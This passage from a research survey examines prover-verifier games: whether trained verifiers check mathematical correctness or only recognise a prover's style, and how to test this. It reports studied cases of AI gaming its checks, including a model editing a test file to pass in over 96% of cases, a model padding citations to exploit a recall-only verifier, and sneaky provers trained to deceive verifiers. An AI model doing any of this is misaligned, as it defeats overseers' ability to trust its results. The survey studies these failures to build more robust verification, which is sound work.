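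This seems to encourage a model to learn style. Liu and colleagues tested the two rewards separately. The table shows the reasoner's accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, averaged over 30 runs.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 54.0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3% |
| With a fixed discriminator, fine-tuned to judge slices | 58.6% |
| Discriminator trained on agreement with correctness | 59.4% |
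| Discriminator trained to recognise the source | 60.2% |
| Discriminator trained on both | 61.3% |

Recognising the source did no harm, and it helped 0.8 points more than agreement with correctness, though that gap is too small to mean much. This may be because Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned the discriminator on another model's judgements of whether slices were sound, so it didn't have to learn to check them from the source labels. The reasoner was also still rewarded for its final answer, which limited how far it could drift toward slices that merely looked like the reference.

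The reasoner's style may also have been close to the reference already, because the reasoner is a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, and the dataset's worked solutions also come from DeepSeek-R1. If so, the second condition for a tell was only weakly met, and the remaining differences between the slices may have had more to do with the quality of the reasoning. This is a guess, since Liu and colleagues did not measure how far the discriminator's verdicts depended on style.

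They did show that the method can transmit style deliberately. They trained a discriminator to distinguish a Gemini model's reasoning from a DeepSeek model's, then trained the reasoner against it on maths problems without showing the reasoner any of the Gemini texts. Before this training, human experts could tell the reasoner's texts from Gemini's 82.3% of the time. Afterwards, the experts could do so 55.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The discriminator's yes-or-no verdicts on slices must therefore have carried a good deal of information about style. A discriminator with the same design could transmit style unintentionally in a game where style and correctness are correlated.

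### When the discriminator is supposed to learn style

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use a discriminator to teach style on purpose. Reinforcement learning on correctness alone can produce answers that are right but not what people want, such as a bug fix that rewrites the whole program. Their method, VARL, multiplies two rewards:

$$
R = \mathbf{1}[\text{the answer passes the check}] \times D.
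$$

The check is automatic; for example, a program must pass a set of tests. $D$ is the discriminator's estimated probability that a human wrote the answer. A wrong answer receives no reward, even if it looks human-written.

Damani and colleagues point out that the discriminator needs to train only on passing answers, because its score matters only for those. If the human answers are also correct, authorship doesn't predict correctness, and the first condition for a tell no longer holds. The discriminator can rely on style freely because something else judges correctness. A prover-verifier game can't use this arrangement directly, since its purpose is to produce a judge for work that no program can check.

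In a bug-fixing task with 22,000 training examples, Damani and colleagues' full method raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. In the comparison run that comes closest to the failure in checkability training, they trained the model on the discriminator's score alone. It learned to make small, human-looking edits, but its accuracy did not improve.

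They conclude that the style of an edit is easier to learn than its correctness. If the discriminator had learned to recognise correct fixes, its score would have served as a check on correctness, and accuracy should have risen. All three conditions appear to hold in this run. The human fixes were correct while many of the model's were not, the size of an edit helped show whether a human or the model wrote it, and size was easier to judge than correctness. This reading assumes that the discriminator also trained on fixes that failed the tests, as their argument requires.

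Even so, the evidence is indirect, because Damani and colleagues observed what the model learned from the discriminator's score, not how the discriminator scored particular fixes. The discriminator may have recognised some wrong fixes without the model learning from that. To measure the discriminator's reliance on style, they would have had to test it on small edits that were wrong and large ones that were right.

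Recognising the author can also be useful. In a second task, a 3-billion-parameter model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by completing one file and returning a test file unchanged, but it could cheat by editing the test file. Models that Damani and colleagues trained on the test result alone cheated in more than 96% of cases, while VARL reduced cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Under VARL, cheating increased briefly around step 30 and then almost disappeared. They attribute this to the discriminator, which began to treat an edited test file as a sign of the model's authorship once cheating became common. Only a tenth of the demonstrations contained cheating, so an edited test file identified both the author and the fault, whereas the size of an edit in the bug-fixing run identified only the author.

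In the third task, writing stories, the discriminator saw the full text. Damani and colleagues report that it relied heavily on length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training. They infer the reliance on length from the training curves and did not test it by changing only a story's length. The inference is reasonable, because one would expect such swings if the length the discriminator favoured kept changing and the model kept adjusting to it. The parallel is only partial, since a story prompt has no right answer and the discriminator was meant to recognise human writing.

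To address this, they showed the discriminator a short description, written by another language model, of each story's plot, style and tone. Training became more stable, and rewards from a separate quality judge were higher. With these descriptions, the model's stories beat human ones in 22% of comparisons, up from 2%.

Descriptions work for stories because they can be short and still convey plot and tone. A maths solution can be wrong in a single digit, so a summary that removes a prover's habits of phrasing might also remove the error, such as 5 × 9 = 36.

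## How to test whether a verifier checks or merely recognises

A verifier can reach high accuracy in training without checking solutions. The one in the earlier example was right 92.5% of the time just by recognising the author. It would do equally well on new problems if the same two provers wrote the solutions, so an ordinary held-out test set wouldn't reveal the flaw. A useful test has to change something that stayed the same in training, such as who writes the solutions or how they are written. Anil and colleagues add that a verifier should also withstand provers more capable than the one it trained with.

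### Freezing the verifier and attacking it

Anil and colleagues freeze the trained verifier and give the prover far more resources. In one version, the prover keeps training against the frozen verifier. In the other, they adjust the prover's message for each problem directly to raise the verifier's acceptance score, using L-BFGS, a powerful optimiser. If the verifier relies on a feature that merely went with "yes" during training, the prover only has to produce that feature in "no" cases to fool it.

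They tried this on two toy tasks. One is the earlier task in which the prover sends one symbol about a bit. They call it the binary erasure channel, after a communication line that can erase a bit but never flip it. A sound verifier answers "1" only when it receives the symbol "1", because the prover can send any of the 14 ambiguous symbols whether the bit is 0 or 1. Training with a prover that always argues for the true answer doesn't push the verifier to be this strict, because any symbol the two converge on works equally well.

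The other task, FindThePlus, is to find a blue plus in a ten-by-ten grid. The prover sends a list of 32 numbers, which the verifier converts into positions for four small windows on the image. The verifier sees only what appears in those windows. A cooperative prover could signal the answer through the positions it chooses, without ever showing the verifier the plus.

The verifiers from the adversarial game scored a perfect 1.0 on both tasks against the further-trained prover. They scored 1.0 on the bit task and 0.99 on FindThePlus against the optimised messages. The verifiers trained with a cooperative prover scored 0 in all four tests.

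Anil and colleagues' tables label these scores "precision", the share of accepted cases that are truly "yes", but the captions call them "specificity", the share of "no" cases that the verifier rejects. The scores of 0 can only be specificity, because the cooperative verifiers still accepted every "yes" case, and with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" cases their precision could not have been below 0.5. A specificity of 0 means the attack succeeded in every "no" case, and 0.99 means it succeeded in about one in a hundred.

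The contrast is large, but the high scores are best cases. On the bit task, Anil and colleagues trained until the frozen verifier passed the test, so the score of 1.0 partly reflects their stopping rule. On FindThePlus, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training, and they report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. These results show that the game can produce a robust verifier, but they don't show how often it does.

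A failed attack is also weaker evidence than a successful one. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier might accept false proofs that are hard to find. The search is harder with language models because an optimiser can't adjust text by tiny amounts, as it can numbers, so researchers usually have to train the prover by reinforcement learning. That training can stall for reasons unrelated to soundness, and a stalled attack would make even a bad verifier look robust. In one experiment in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a reward based only on outcomes gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 training steps.

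In the same work, an exact verifier scored every output alongside the flawed one, which made a successful attack visible. The flawed verifier measured only recall, so it credited an explanation for relevant citations without penalising irrelevant ones. After 150 steps, its score had reached 0.974, while the exact verifier's score had fallen from 0.731 to 0.692. The model had raised the flawed verifier's score by adding citations, from an average of 6.1 to 7.4.

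Researchers who attack the verifier in a prover-verifier game need to look at the outputs in the same way, because a successful attack can exploit many weaknesses. If the verifier accepts gibberish, it has been hacked, but not necessarily through a tell. If it accepts a wrong solution in the helpful prover's style, it may be relying on a tell, or the error may be too subtle for it to find. To distinguish these explanations, one could make the error blatant, for instance by changing the age of Shawna's father from 36 to 3,600. If the verifier still accepts the solution, it isn't checking that step.

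### New provers trained only to deceive

Kirchner and colleagues ran a version of this attack on language models. The sneaky prover needed more and more steps during checkability training, but this might have been because it shared weights with the helpful prover rather than because the verifiers improved. The researchers therefore trained new provers solely for the sneaky role, which shared no weights with a helpful prover.

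Kirchner and colleagues used three rewards for their attacks. Two were the formulas from the main experiments, SRC, which prioritises convincingness, and CGC, which prioritises a wrong answer. Attacks using these formulas counted as successful if 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones. The third reward was the verifier's score alone. They call this attack "goodharting", after the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. It counted as successful if the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

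Over five rounds of checkability training, all three attacks took longer to succeed, and larger verifiers were harder to exploit. In round 0, the verifier had learned only from the untrained prover's solutions. After that round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Against one with a thousandth, as in the main experiment, the SRC and goodharting attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

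The goodharting attack is a poor test for tells. Suppose a verifier accepts everything in the helpful style, and the attacking prover adopts that style while getting 60% of its answers right. The verifier then accepts every wrong solution, but the attack doesn't count as successful because accuracy never falls below 20%. The SRC and CGC attacks are more informative because they reward the prover for wrong answers.

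The larger verifier's resistance to those two attacks is the best evidence that checkability training can produce a verifier that does more than recognise one easily copied style, but it isn't conclusive. The attackers came from the same model family as the earlier sneaky provers, so they may have adopted styles the verifier had already learned to reject, and 8,000 steps may have been too few for them to learn others. A harder test would start the attacker from the trained helpful prover, which already writes in a style the verifier accepts. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks far from complete and recommend adding standard ones, including some that use the verifier's internal weights.

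The smaller verifier's failures are harder to interpret. Kirchner and colleagues report how long the attacks took but don't sort the successful solutions by the weakness they exploited, so their results don't show whether the verifier relied on style or was too weak to find the errors.

Kim and Lee used a less demanding test. Their sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1, from which they infer that the verifier became more robust. But a single translator played both roles, so the test leaves open the question about shared weights that the experiment with sneaky-only provers was meant to answer.

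### Choosing among the helpful prover's solutions

Recognising the prover's role doesn't help a verifier tell correct solutions from incorrect ones if they all come from the same role. Kirchner and colleagues ran a test of this kind, called balanced best-of-$n$. For each test problem, they drew up to 2,560 solutions from the current round's helpful prover. They then combined $n/2$ correct solutions with $n/2$ incorrect ones and checked whether the verifier scored a correct one highest. They left out problems with too few correct or too few incorrect solutions.

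Half of the solutions are always correct, so a more accurate prover doesn't automatically improve the result. A verifier that recognises only the role, such as the one that was right 92.5% of the time, would give all these solutions much the same score and pick a correct one about half the time, whatever the value of $n$.

With $n = 2$, the result is the chance that a correct solution outscores an incorrect one to the same problem, which is the ROC AUC within a problem. Larger values of $n$ also expose rare weaknesses. Suppose one in a hundred incorrect solutions has a feature that raises its score above that of any correct solution, while the rest score lower. With $n = 2$, the verifier picks a correct solution 99% of the time. With $n = 200$, it does so only if none of the 100 incorrect solutions has the feature, which has a probability of $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

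Kirchner and colleagues found that the results improved over the rounds, which is good evidence that the verifiers didn't rely on role alone. But the verifier and the prover both changed in each round, so the later verifiers may have been better judges or the later solutions may have been easier to judge. Testing every verifier on every round's solutions would distinguish between these explanations.

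The test also can't rule out tells that vary within one prover's writing, such as hedging when it is unsure. The helpful prover's mistakes are accidents that nobody trained it to hide, so a verifier might catch them and still miss a deliberate error.

### Human readers

Kirchner and colleagues also had 75 contractors judge solutions from the helpful prover at the end of each round, from the untrained prover and from the prover trained only for correct answers. Each contractor saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, had 45 seconds per solution and worked for at most four hours. The instructions ruled out calculators and scratch paper and asked contractors to overlook awkward language and concentrate on the maths. The contractors received no feedback on whether their verdicts were right.

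The researchers collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four people whose verdicts were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Over the rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and more quickly. By the end, they judged them about as well as the untrained prover's solutions, even though the helpful prover now solved many more problems.

This is only indirect evidence about the verifier. The contractors had not studied thousands of labelled solutions by the two provers, so they are unlikely to have learned to recognise the provers by their style. If the verifier had rewarded only a recognisable style, training would have done little to make the helpful prover's solutions easier to check. But a tidy layout could be part of that style and happen to help human readers.

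A more direct test would be to have people look for the errors in wrong solutions that deceive the verifier. If a sneaky prover can convince the verifier with style alone, it doesn't need to hide its errors, so people should spot many of them. Against a verifier that checks correctness, the prover has to make its errors subtle, and people should find them harder to spot as the verifier improves.

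Kirchner and colleagues observed the second pattern. People judged the sneaky solutions fairly accurately at first and less accurately in later rounds. But this result comes from a pilot with ten people, who had a minute for each solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Fatigue could therefore have caused the decline, while practice could have hidden part of a real one. The paper's abstract reports the falling accuracy without this caveat, but its appendix describes the pilot as potentially flawed. The main study, which mixed solutions from different rounds, did not include sneaky ones.

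Kim and Lee did not test their solutions on people. They report only that the faithful translator's solutions generally became shorter and more structured, which could also be a change of style.

### What a role classifier can show

The small classifiers that Kirchner and colleagues trained to identify a prover's role had an ROC AUC near 0.5 in the last SRC round and near 1 under CGC. Neither result is enough to determine whether the verifier checks correctness.

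A low AUC may only mean that the classifier was too weak. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) makes this precise by defining information relative to the models an observer can use. If $\mathcal{V}$ is that family of models, the usable information that $X$ gives about $Y$ is

$$
I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).
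$$

$X$ is a solution and $Y$ is the role in which the prover wrote it. Each $H_{\mathcal{V}}$ is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any model in the family can achieve when predicting $Y$, first without seeing $X$ and then with it. With equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions, a family can extract at least as much information about the role as any smaller family it contains, and possibly much more. A small classifier therefore gives only a lower limit on what a larger verifier could recognise.

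Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, show how much accuracy can depend on the classifier. They trained classifiers to identify which of four base models (models not yet trained to follow instructions) had written a text, a task where guessing would score 25%. A classifier built on BERT, an older language model, reached 66.0%, while one built on the newer LLM2vec reached 87.3%. More training data also helped, up to about 10,000 texts per model, whereas Kirchner and colleagues trained their classifiers on a small dataset. A convincing null result would need a classifier at least as capable as the verifier, trained on at least as many examples.

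A high AUC shows that the provers differ recognisably, but it doesn't show that a particular verifier uses the difference. Such a difference isn't inevitable. When Sun and colleagues compared texts that one model had generated with different sampling methods, their classifier was right at most 59.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a model's internal activations. Even if a probe can detect the prover's role in a verifier's activations, the verifier's score may not depend on that role. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) found that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. In controlled tests, probes detected some properties well above chance even when those properties were random noise in the training data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability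 research, likewise warns that a representation can contain information that the rest of the model never uses.

### Changing only the style

One can test whether a verifier uses style by changing a solution's style, leaving the maths alone and seeing whether the score changes. Comparing the average scores of two styles isn't enough, because a verifier that checks perfectly will also score the sneaky style lower on average if most solutions in that style are wrong.

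*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method of this kind for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Another language model rewrites a response to change a single attribute, then rewrites the result to restore that attribute. The method compares the scores of the two rewrites, rather than those of the original and the first rewrite, because rewriting also makes other changes, such as correcting typos, and both rewrites contain them.

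Applied to a sneaky solution $z$, with $\text{Re}(z,1)$ for a version in the helpful style and $\text{Re}(z,0)$ for one in the sneaky style, the effect of style on the verifier's score is

$$
\delta = V\big(x, \text{Re}(z,1)\big) - V\big(x, \text{Re}(\text{Re}(z,1),0)\big).
$$

Suppose the verifier gives the original a score of −1, the version rewritten in the helpful style 1.2, and the version rewritten back into the original style −0.4 (these scores are invented). If we compare the original with the first rewrite, style appears to add 2.2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives 1.6 points, because the other 0.6 came from general tidying.

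Reber and colleagues prove that the average of such differences is unbiased if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the score independently of everything else. In maths, the rewriting model may also correct an error such as 5 × 9 = 36. A program can compare the final answers, but someone also has to confirm that the original error is still there. Even if the score doesn't change, the verifier may still be recognising the source, because some traces of authorship survive rewriting. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source of more than 90% of texts after another model had rephrased or translated them.

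Kirchner and colleagues did not run this test on their verifiers. It would be most informative alongside the reverse comparison, which keeps the style the same and changes only the correctness, as in a near-miss pair. If a verifier checks correctness, its score should change a lot when an error is introduced and very little when the style changes.

### What each test predicts

The table compares a verifier that checks the maths well with one that only recognises the provers' styles. These are extreme cases, and real verifiers probably fall in between.

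| Test | Verifier that checks | Verifier that recognises style |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on solutions by the training provers | high | high |
| Frozen verifier against a further-trained prover or optimised messages | still rejects wrong solutions | accepts wrong solutions once the attack finds an accepted style |
| New sneaky-only prover, rewarded for wrong answers | attack fails or takes many steps | attack succeeds once the prover finds an accepted style |
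| Balanced best-of-$n$ on the helpful prover's solutions | well above 50% | about 50%, unless style varies with correctness within the role |
| People judging wrong solutions that the verifier accepts | errors are hard to spot | errors can be easy to spot |
| Role classifier as capable as the verifier | AUC can be high or low | AUC is high |
| Rewriting a wrong solution in the helpful style | score stays low | score rises |
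| Correcting the error without changing the style | score rises | score hardly changes |

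## Making incorrect solutions resemble correct ones

Near-miss pairs can be used to train a verifier as well as to test it. If every incorrect solution in the training data is identical to a correct one except for the error, recognising styles doesn't help the verifier. This remedy changes what the sneaky prover writes but not the verifier's loss function.

### One solution and its near-miss

Here is a short solution to the problem about Shawna's father, next to a near-miss.

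| Correct solution | Near-miss |
|---|---|
| Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. | Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, so she is 3 × 3 = 9. |
| Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 9 = 45. | Her father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 5 × 9 = 36. |
| The answer is 45. | The answer is 36. |

The two texts have the same length, layout and wording. Any verifier that scores only style must therefore give them the same score, so it ranks the pair at chance, with a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

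Now suppose the verifier's score is the sum of a style score $S(z)$ and the result of a check $C(x,z)$. Since $S(z^{+}) = S(z^{-})$ in a near-miss pair, the difference between the scores is

$$
V(x,z^{+}) - V(x,z^{-}) = C(x,z^{+}) - C(x,z^{-}).
$$

The two solutions in a near-miss pair share a style, so only a better correctness check can reduce the loss. In the earlier example with two separated provers, a correctness check that was right 85% of the time changed none of the verdicts, because the stylistic cue was more reliable. On near-miss pairs, the same check would rank 85% of the pairs correctly, if its errors on the two solutions are independent and the verifier guesses when both pass or both fail.

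Style cancels out only if training compares each near-miss with the solution it copies, or at least if every style is equally common among correct and incorrect solutions. If training also compares the correct solution with an unrelated incorrect one in a different style, the verifier can use style again.

The argument holds only if the sneaky prover can copy style easily, its change makes a correct solution incorrect, and the copying leaves no trace of its own. All three conditions are met in the example, but any of them may fail when a model makes thousands of edits.

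### Letting the sneaky prover write second

A language model can easily imitate a correct solution that is in its prompt. In checkability training, the helpful and sneaky provers write independently, so the sneaky prover has no correct solution to copy and can match the helpful style only through trial and error.

The order in which the two provers write therefore matters, separately from whether the verifier or the prover moves first. In the toy game with styles A and B, the rule "accept A" could survive because the sneaky prover never wrote in A. If the sneaky prover is given a correct solution in A before it writes, it can get a wrong solution accepted just by changing a number. A 2026 workshop abstract, *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, reports that verifiers generalised better when the sneaky prover wrote after seeing the helpful solution.

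A sneaky prover that sees the correct solution can copy it but does not have to. If the verifier rejects only styles that have appeared in wrong solutions, the prover can still ignore the correct solution and switch to a new style, C. A stricter design prevents this by allowing the prover to change only one part of a correct solution.

### Self-Play Critic: rewriting one correct step

*SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the stricter design. Its method, Self-Play Critic, trains two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One copy, the sneaky generator, reads a problem and the first steps of a correct solution, then rewrites the last of those steps so that it is wrong. The other copy, the critic, is the verifier. It reads the problem and the steps, writes a short analysis, and then gives a verdict on the last step.

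The correct and altered versions are identical before the last step. Both end at that step, so no later line can reveal the edit by still using the old number.

Chen and colleagues first trained both models using PRM800K, an OpenAI dataset of 800,000 solution steps written by GPT models and labelled by people. For the generator, they took pairs of a correct and an incorrect step that follow the same partial solution. GPT-4 explained how to turn the correct step into the incorrect one using one of five kinds of error: faulty logic, miscalculation, a misread condition, a wrong rule or formula, or a wrong approach. This gave 13,000 examples. For the critic, a reasoning model wrote long critiques of labelled steps, GPT-4o shortened them, and the researchers kept the 21,800 whose verdicts agreed with the human labels. The abstract's claim that the method needs no manual step labels therefore holds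 only for the game that follows this training.

In the game, three language models write new solutions, and the researchers pick a random step from a correct one. The sneaky generator rewrites that step. To test whether the new step is wrong, the model that wrote the solution completes it several times from each version of the step. Chen and colleagues keep the pair only if at least 75% of the completions from the original step reach the right answer and none of those from the altered step do. At first, only 21.5% of the altered steps led a 7-billion-parameter solver to a wrong answer. After two rounds of training, 33.6% did.

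The critic judges a mix of altered steps that passed this filter and steps from correct solutions. It receives a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for an incorrect one. The generator receives 1 if its step passes the filter and deceives the critic, and −1 otherwise. Each round of reinforcement learning gave the critic 6,000 to 7,000 new examples.

### What the critic learned

Chen and colleagues tested the critic on three sets of human-labelled steps, half of them correct and half wrong. Each score in the table is the average of the percentage of correct steps that a model accepts and the percentage of wrong steps that it rejects, so guessing would score 50.

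| Model | ProcessBench | PRM800K | DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before any training | 62.8 | 52.8 | 48.2 |
| Critic after learning from labelled steps | 70.8 | 71.0 | 54.9 |
| Critic after round 1 of the game | 76.8 | 72.8 | 58.8 |
| Critic after round 2 of the game | 77.7 | 75.8 | 60.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.2 | 71.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 70.1 | 68.5 | 49.9 |
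| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K, trained to score steps | 69.7 | 73.6 | 58.5 |

The critic also helped other models solve problems. It checked each step as they wrote it, and they rewrote any step in which it found an error, up to five times. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 47.0% to 54.5% and that of Qwen2.5-32B from 78.0% to 83.0%. The results on the 30 harder problems of AIME 2024 are less clear. With a majority vote over five attempts, the critic raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 16.7% to 23.3%, a difference of two problems. Without a vote, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with the critic than alone.

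These gains alone don't show that the critic has avoided relying on style. Every altered step comes from the sneaky generator and counts as wrong, while every correct step comes from one of the solvers. Authorship therefore still predicts the correct verdict perfectly, so the design works only if the critic can't recognise the generator's edits by their style.

A critic that had only learned to recognise those edits would miss errors that models make by accident. Something like this happened on DeltaBench, which contains long solutions by reasoning models. Over the two rounds, the share of wrong steps that the critic rejected fell from 64.0% to 52.8%, and the whole gain came from accepting more correct steps (68.2%, up from 45.9%). But the figures would be the same if the critic had become more lenient in general and somewhat better at recognising correct steps.

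PRM800K is the more informative test because it contains 1,341 pairs in which a correct and a wrong step follow the same partial solution, and neither step comes from the sneaky generator. Recognising the generator's edits would not help the critic there. After two rounds, the critic still rejected more of the wrong steps (76.9%, up from 74.2%) and accepted more of the correct ones (74.8%, up from 67.8%), so it must have learned something about correctness. Most of the improvement again came from rejecting fewer correct steps.

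### Ablations, and one that is missing

Chen and colleagues varied several parts of the method and measured the critic on ProcessBench. The balance between the generator and the critic had the largest effect. After round 1, the new generator deceived the new critic with only 13.2% of its valid errors, and training on games between these two lowered the critic's score from 76.8 to 72.0. The new generator deceived the original critic 32.5% of the time, and training on their games instead raised the score to 77.7. The researchers suspect the critic learns little from an opponent it almost always beats.

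The critic also did better when its training data contained both a right and a wrong critique of the same step (76.8 after round 1, compared with 75.0). These are pairs of critiques, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of near-miss pairs of steps.

The penalty for steps that fail the filter was essential for the generator. After round 1, 12.1% of the altered steps derailed the solver without the penalty, compared with 25.4% with it.

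In every run, the generator saw the correct step before writing a wrong one. The experiments therefore show that a game built on near-misses can improve a critic, but they don't show that the resemblance causes the improvement. The game also has no helpful prover. The correct steps come from ordinary models that the game doesn't train, so it doesn't make their solutions easier to check, which was the original purpose of checkability training.

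Corrupted solutions can also train the model that solves the problems. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) have one model replace about a tenth of its own correct reasoning with a misleading passage, then learn to reach the right answer from there. On school maths problems that the four tested models could otherwise solve reliably, training raised accuracy after such a corruption from below 15% to above 95%. GPT-5 wrote the corruptions for this test, so the skill carried over to errors written by a different model. However, the method does not train a separate verifier.

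### Two translators of the same solution

In Kim and Lee's "decoupled" variant of the game, the faithful and sneaky translators both start from the same solution, written by a solver trained only for correct answers. The sneaky translator also sees the true answer.

The aim was to remove the "legibility tax", the accuracy a prover loses when it is trained to be checkable. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the faithful translator 56.9%, because the translator kept the solver's answer in 99.8% of cases. In Kim and Lee's reproduction of the ordinary game, the helpful prover was right only 22.3% of the time.

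Comparing the translator with the ordinary prover exaggerates the benefit of separating solving from rewriting. The translator wrote its solution after reading the solver's full reasoning, while the ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution straight away. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the ordinary prover's lack of prior reasoning could be another main cause of the gap.

The shared starting text makes incorrect solutions likely to resemble correct ones but doesn't guarantee it. The sneaky translator's prompt allows it either to follow the solver's reasoning or to invent a flawed solution. When the solver is wrong, the sneaky translator can just tidy up the solver's work. Both translators may then write incorrect solutions, with no correct one to compare them with.

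Those cases also make role a weaker predictor of correctness, a useful side effect that Kim and Lee don't discuss. The solver is wrong 43% of the time, so a faithful translator writes many wrong solutions too. Suppose the sneaky translator is always wrong and each role writes 100 solutions. A verifier that accepts every faithful solution and rejects every sneaky one is right in 157 of 200 cases, or 78.5%, compared with 92.5% in the earlier example.

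More importantly, the verifier now benefits from being able to check correctness, even imperfectly. A check must be more than 57% reliable to change a verdict on a faithful solution, compared with more than 90% for helpful solutions in the earlier example. A verifier with the 85% check would do best to follow it on faithful solutions, which would raise its accuracy on them from 57% to 85%.

This protection comes from the solver's mistakes and would weaken with a better solver. It isn't unique to the decoupled game, since a helpful prover that is right only 22.3% of the time is even harder to identify as helpful. Kim and Lee's main text reports no separability measurement, so it is unknown how recognisable the two translators were.

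The reward, which adapts SRC, penalises a faithful translation of a wrong answer. If the translation scores above the batch average, it earns minus its standardised score, so a more convincing translation loses more. If it scores at or below the average, it earns −2. The best result is therefore a score just above the average, where the penalty is close to zero. In the idealised game in Kim and Lee's theorem, by contrast, a faithful translator gains by making even a wrong answer convincing.

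### Edits can leave a trace

An editing model may leave a recognisable pattern in the passage it changes, even if the rest of the text is identical. For example, it might choose round numbers or write slightly longer steps than the original model. The adversarial reward discourages such habits, because the generator loses when the critic recognises its edits. But the generator may just replace one habit with another, as it may when writing whole solutions.

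*TraceForge* (2026) shows that pairing alone doesn't prevent shortcuts. A critic was trained on 10,000 matched pairs to tell real reasoning texts from generated ones. When the critic was smaller than the generator, it soon "fitted shortcuts". It did well on unseen pairs, but the generator could learn nothing from it. Making the critic at least as large as the generator solved the problem, but doing so in a prover-verifier game would defeat the purpose of having a weak model check a strong one. However, the pairs were less closely matched than near-misses, and the critic was trained to recognise the source of a text, not to find errors.

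Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) give a more direct warning in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*. They inserted errors into correct worked solutions and trained small models to announce and correct each mistake. They then cut off solutions just after an error and recorded how often the model noticed it. Some of these errors came from the program that had produced the training errors. Others were natural errors made by a twin model trained only on correct solutions.

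| Model and task | Inserted errors noticed | Natural errors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| gemma-3-1B, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

For multiplication, Wu and colleagues ruled out the simplest way the inserted errors could have been of the wrong kind. For each of 100 natural errors, they drew 10,000 inserted errors at the same point, and in more than 95% of cases at least one matched the natural error exactly.

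Since the program could produce the same wrong steps, the models probably relied on how an error fits its context. The program placed errors at random, whereas a model tends to make them where a calculation is hard, and those errors look plausible to a similar model. An error that seems out of place is a tell, because a verifier can use it to reject the solution without calculating anything. These small models had to correct a solution as they wrote it, so a separate verifier might do better. A generator rewarded for deceiving the verifier would also learn to avoid implausible errors.

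One precaution is to have the generator also edit correct steps without making them wrong. The generator would then have edited both steps in a pair, so signs of editing would no longer predict which one is correct. Self-Play Critic already produces candidates for this, because many altered steps fail the filter and some of them must still be correct.

### Errors that near-misses leave out

A verifier trained on correct solutions with one altered step may miss errors that changing a single line can't produce, such as an unsuitable overall approach, an omitted case, or several vague steps that add up to an unjustified conclusion.

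In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) built a game much like Self-Play Critic. A generator corrupts one step of a reference solution, and a model that scores steps learns to detect the error. During training, the generator moved from simple miscounts to subtler errors, such as taking a plain average of probabilities when the problem required a weighted one. They report that models guided by their method were 3.4 percentage points more accurate than those guided by the strongest comparable method, although a plain average of their published scores gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

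Even so, the trained verifier kept missing one kind of error: using a theorem where its conditions don't hold. For example, it accepted a solution that applied a test for alternating series to a series whose signs don't alternate with every term. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their generator was too weak to produce such errors, so the verifier never had to learn to find them.

Self-Play Critic shows a similar limit. After round 1, its critic caught 86.8% of the generator's valid errors and 86.1% of the wrong steps in PRM800K, but only 49.3% of those in DeltaBench. The generator had learned from PRM800K how to make errors, so the critic had practised on errors like those and did worse on a different sort of solution. Verifiers therefore still need to train on mistakes that provers make by accident, even when near-misses are added to their training data.

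### When the filter labels a step wrongly

The second premise, that the change makes the solution incorrect, depends on the filter in Self-Play Critic. The filter measures whether a model can still reach the right answer, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct.

A wrong step can lead to a right answer. Juneja and colleagues give a calculus example in which a solver cancels a factor that equals zero at the point in question and still gets the correct value. A filter based on completions would label that step correct. They instead label steps with a program that compares each one with a reference solution, including the numbers and the order of operations. This avoids the mistake but could reject a valid step that takes a different route.

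The filter can also label a correct step as wrong. Suppose the generator rewrites a step so that it is still true, but so clumsy that the solver succeeds only half of the time. With four completions, there is a 1 in 16 chance that all of them fail. If 25 of 100 altered steps are wrong and the other 75 are merely clumsy, about 5 of the 30 steps that pass the filter have the wrong label. With 16 completions, such mistakes would almost disappear. Chen and colleagues don't state how many completions they used.

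Labels that mark correct steps as wrong because the wording confused a solver would do more harm than random noise, since a critic trained on them would learn to reject a style.

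## Changing the verifier's data and training

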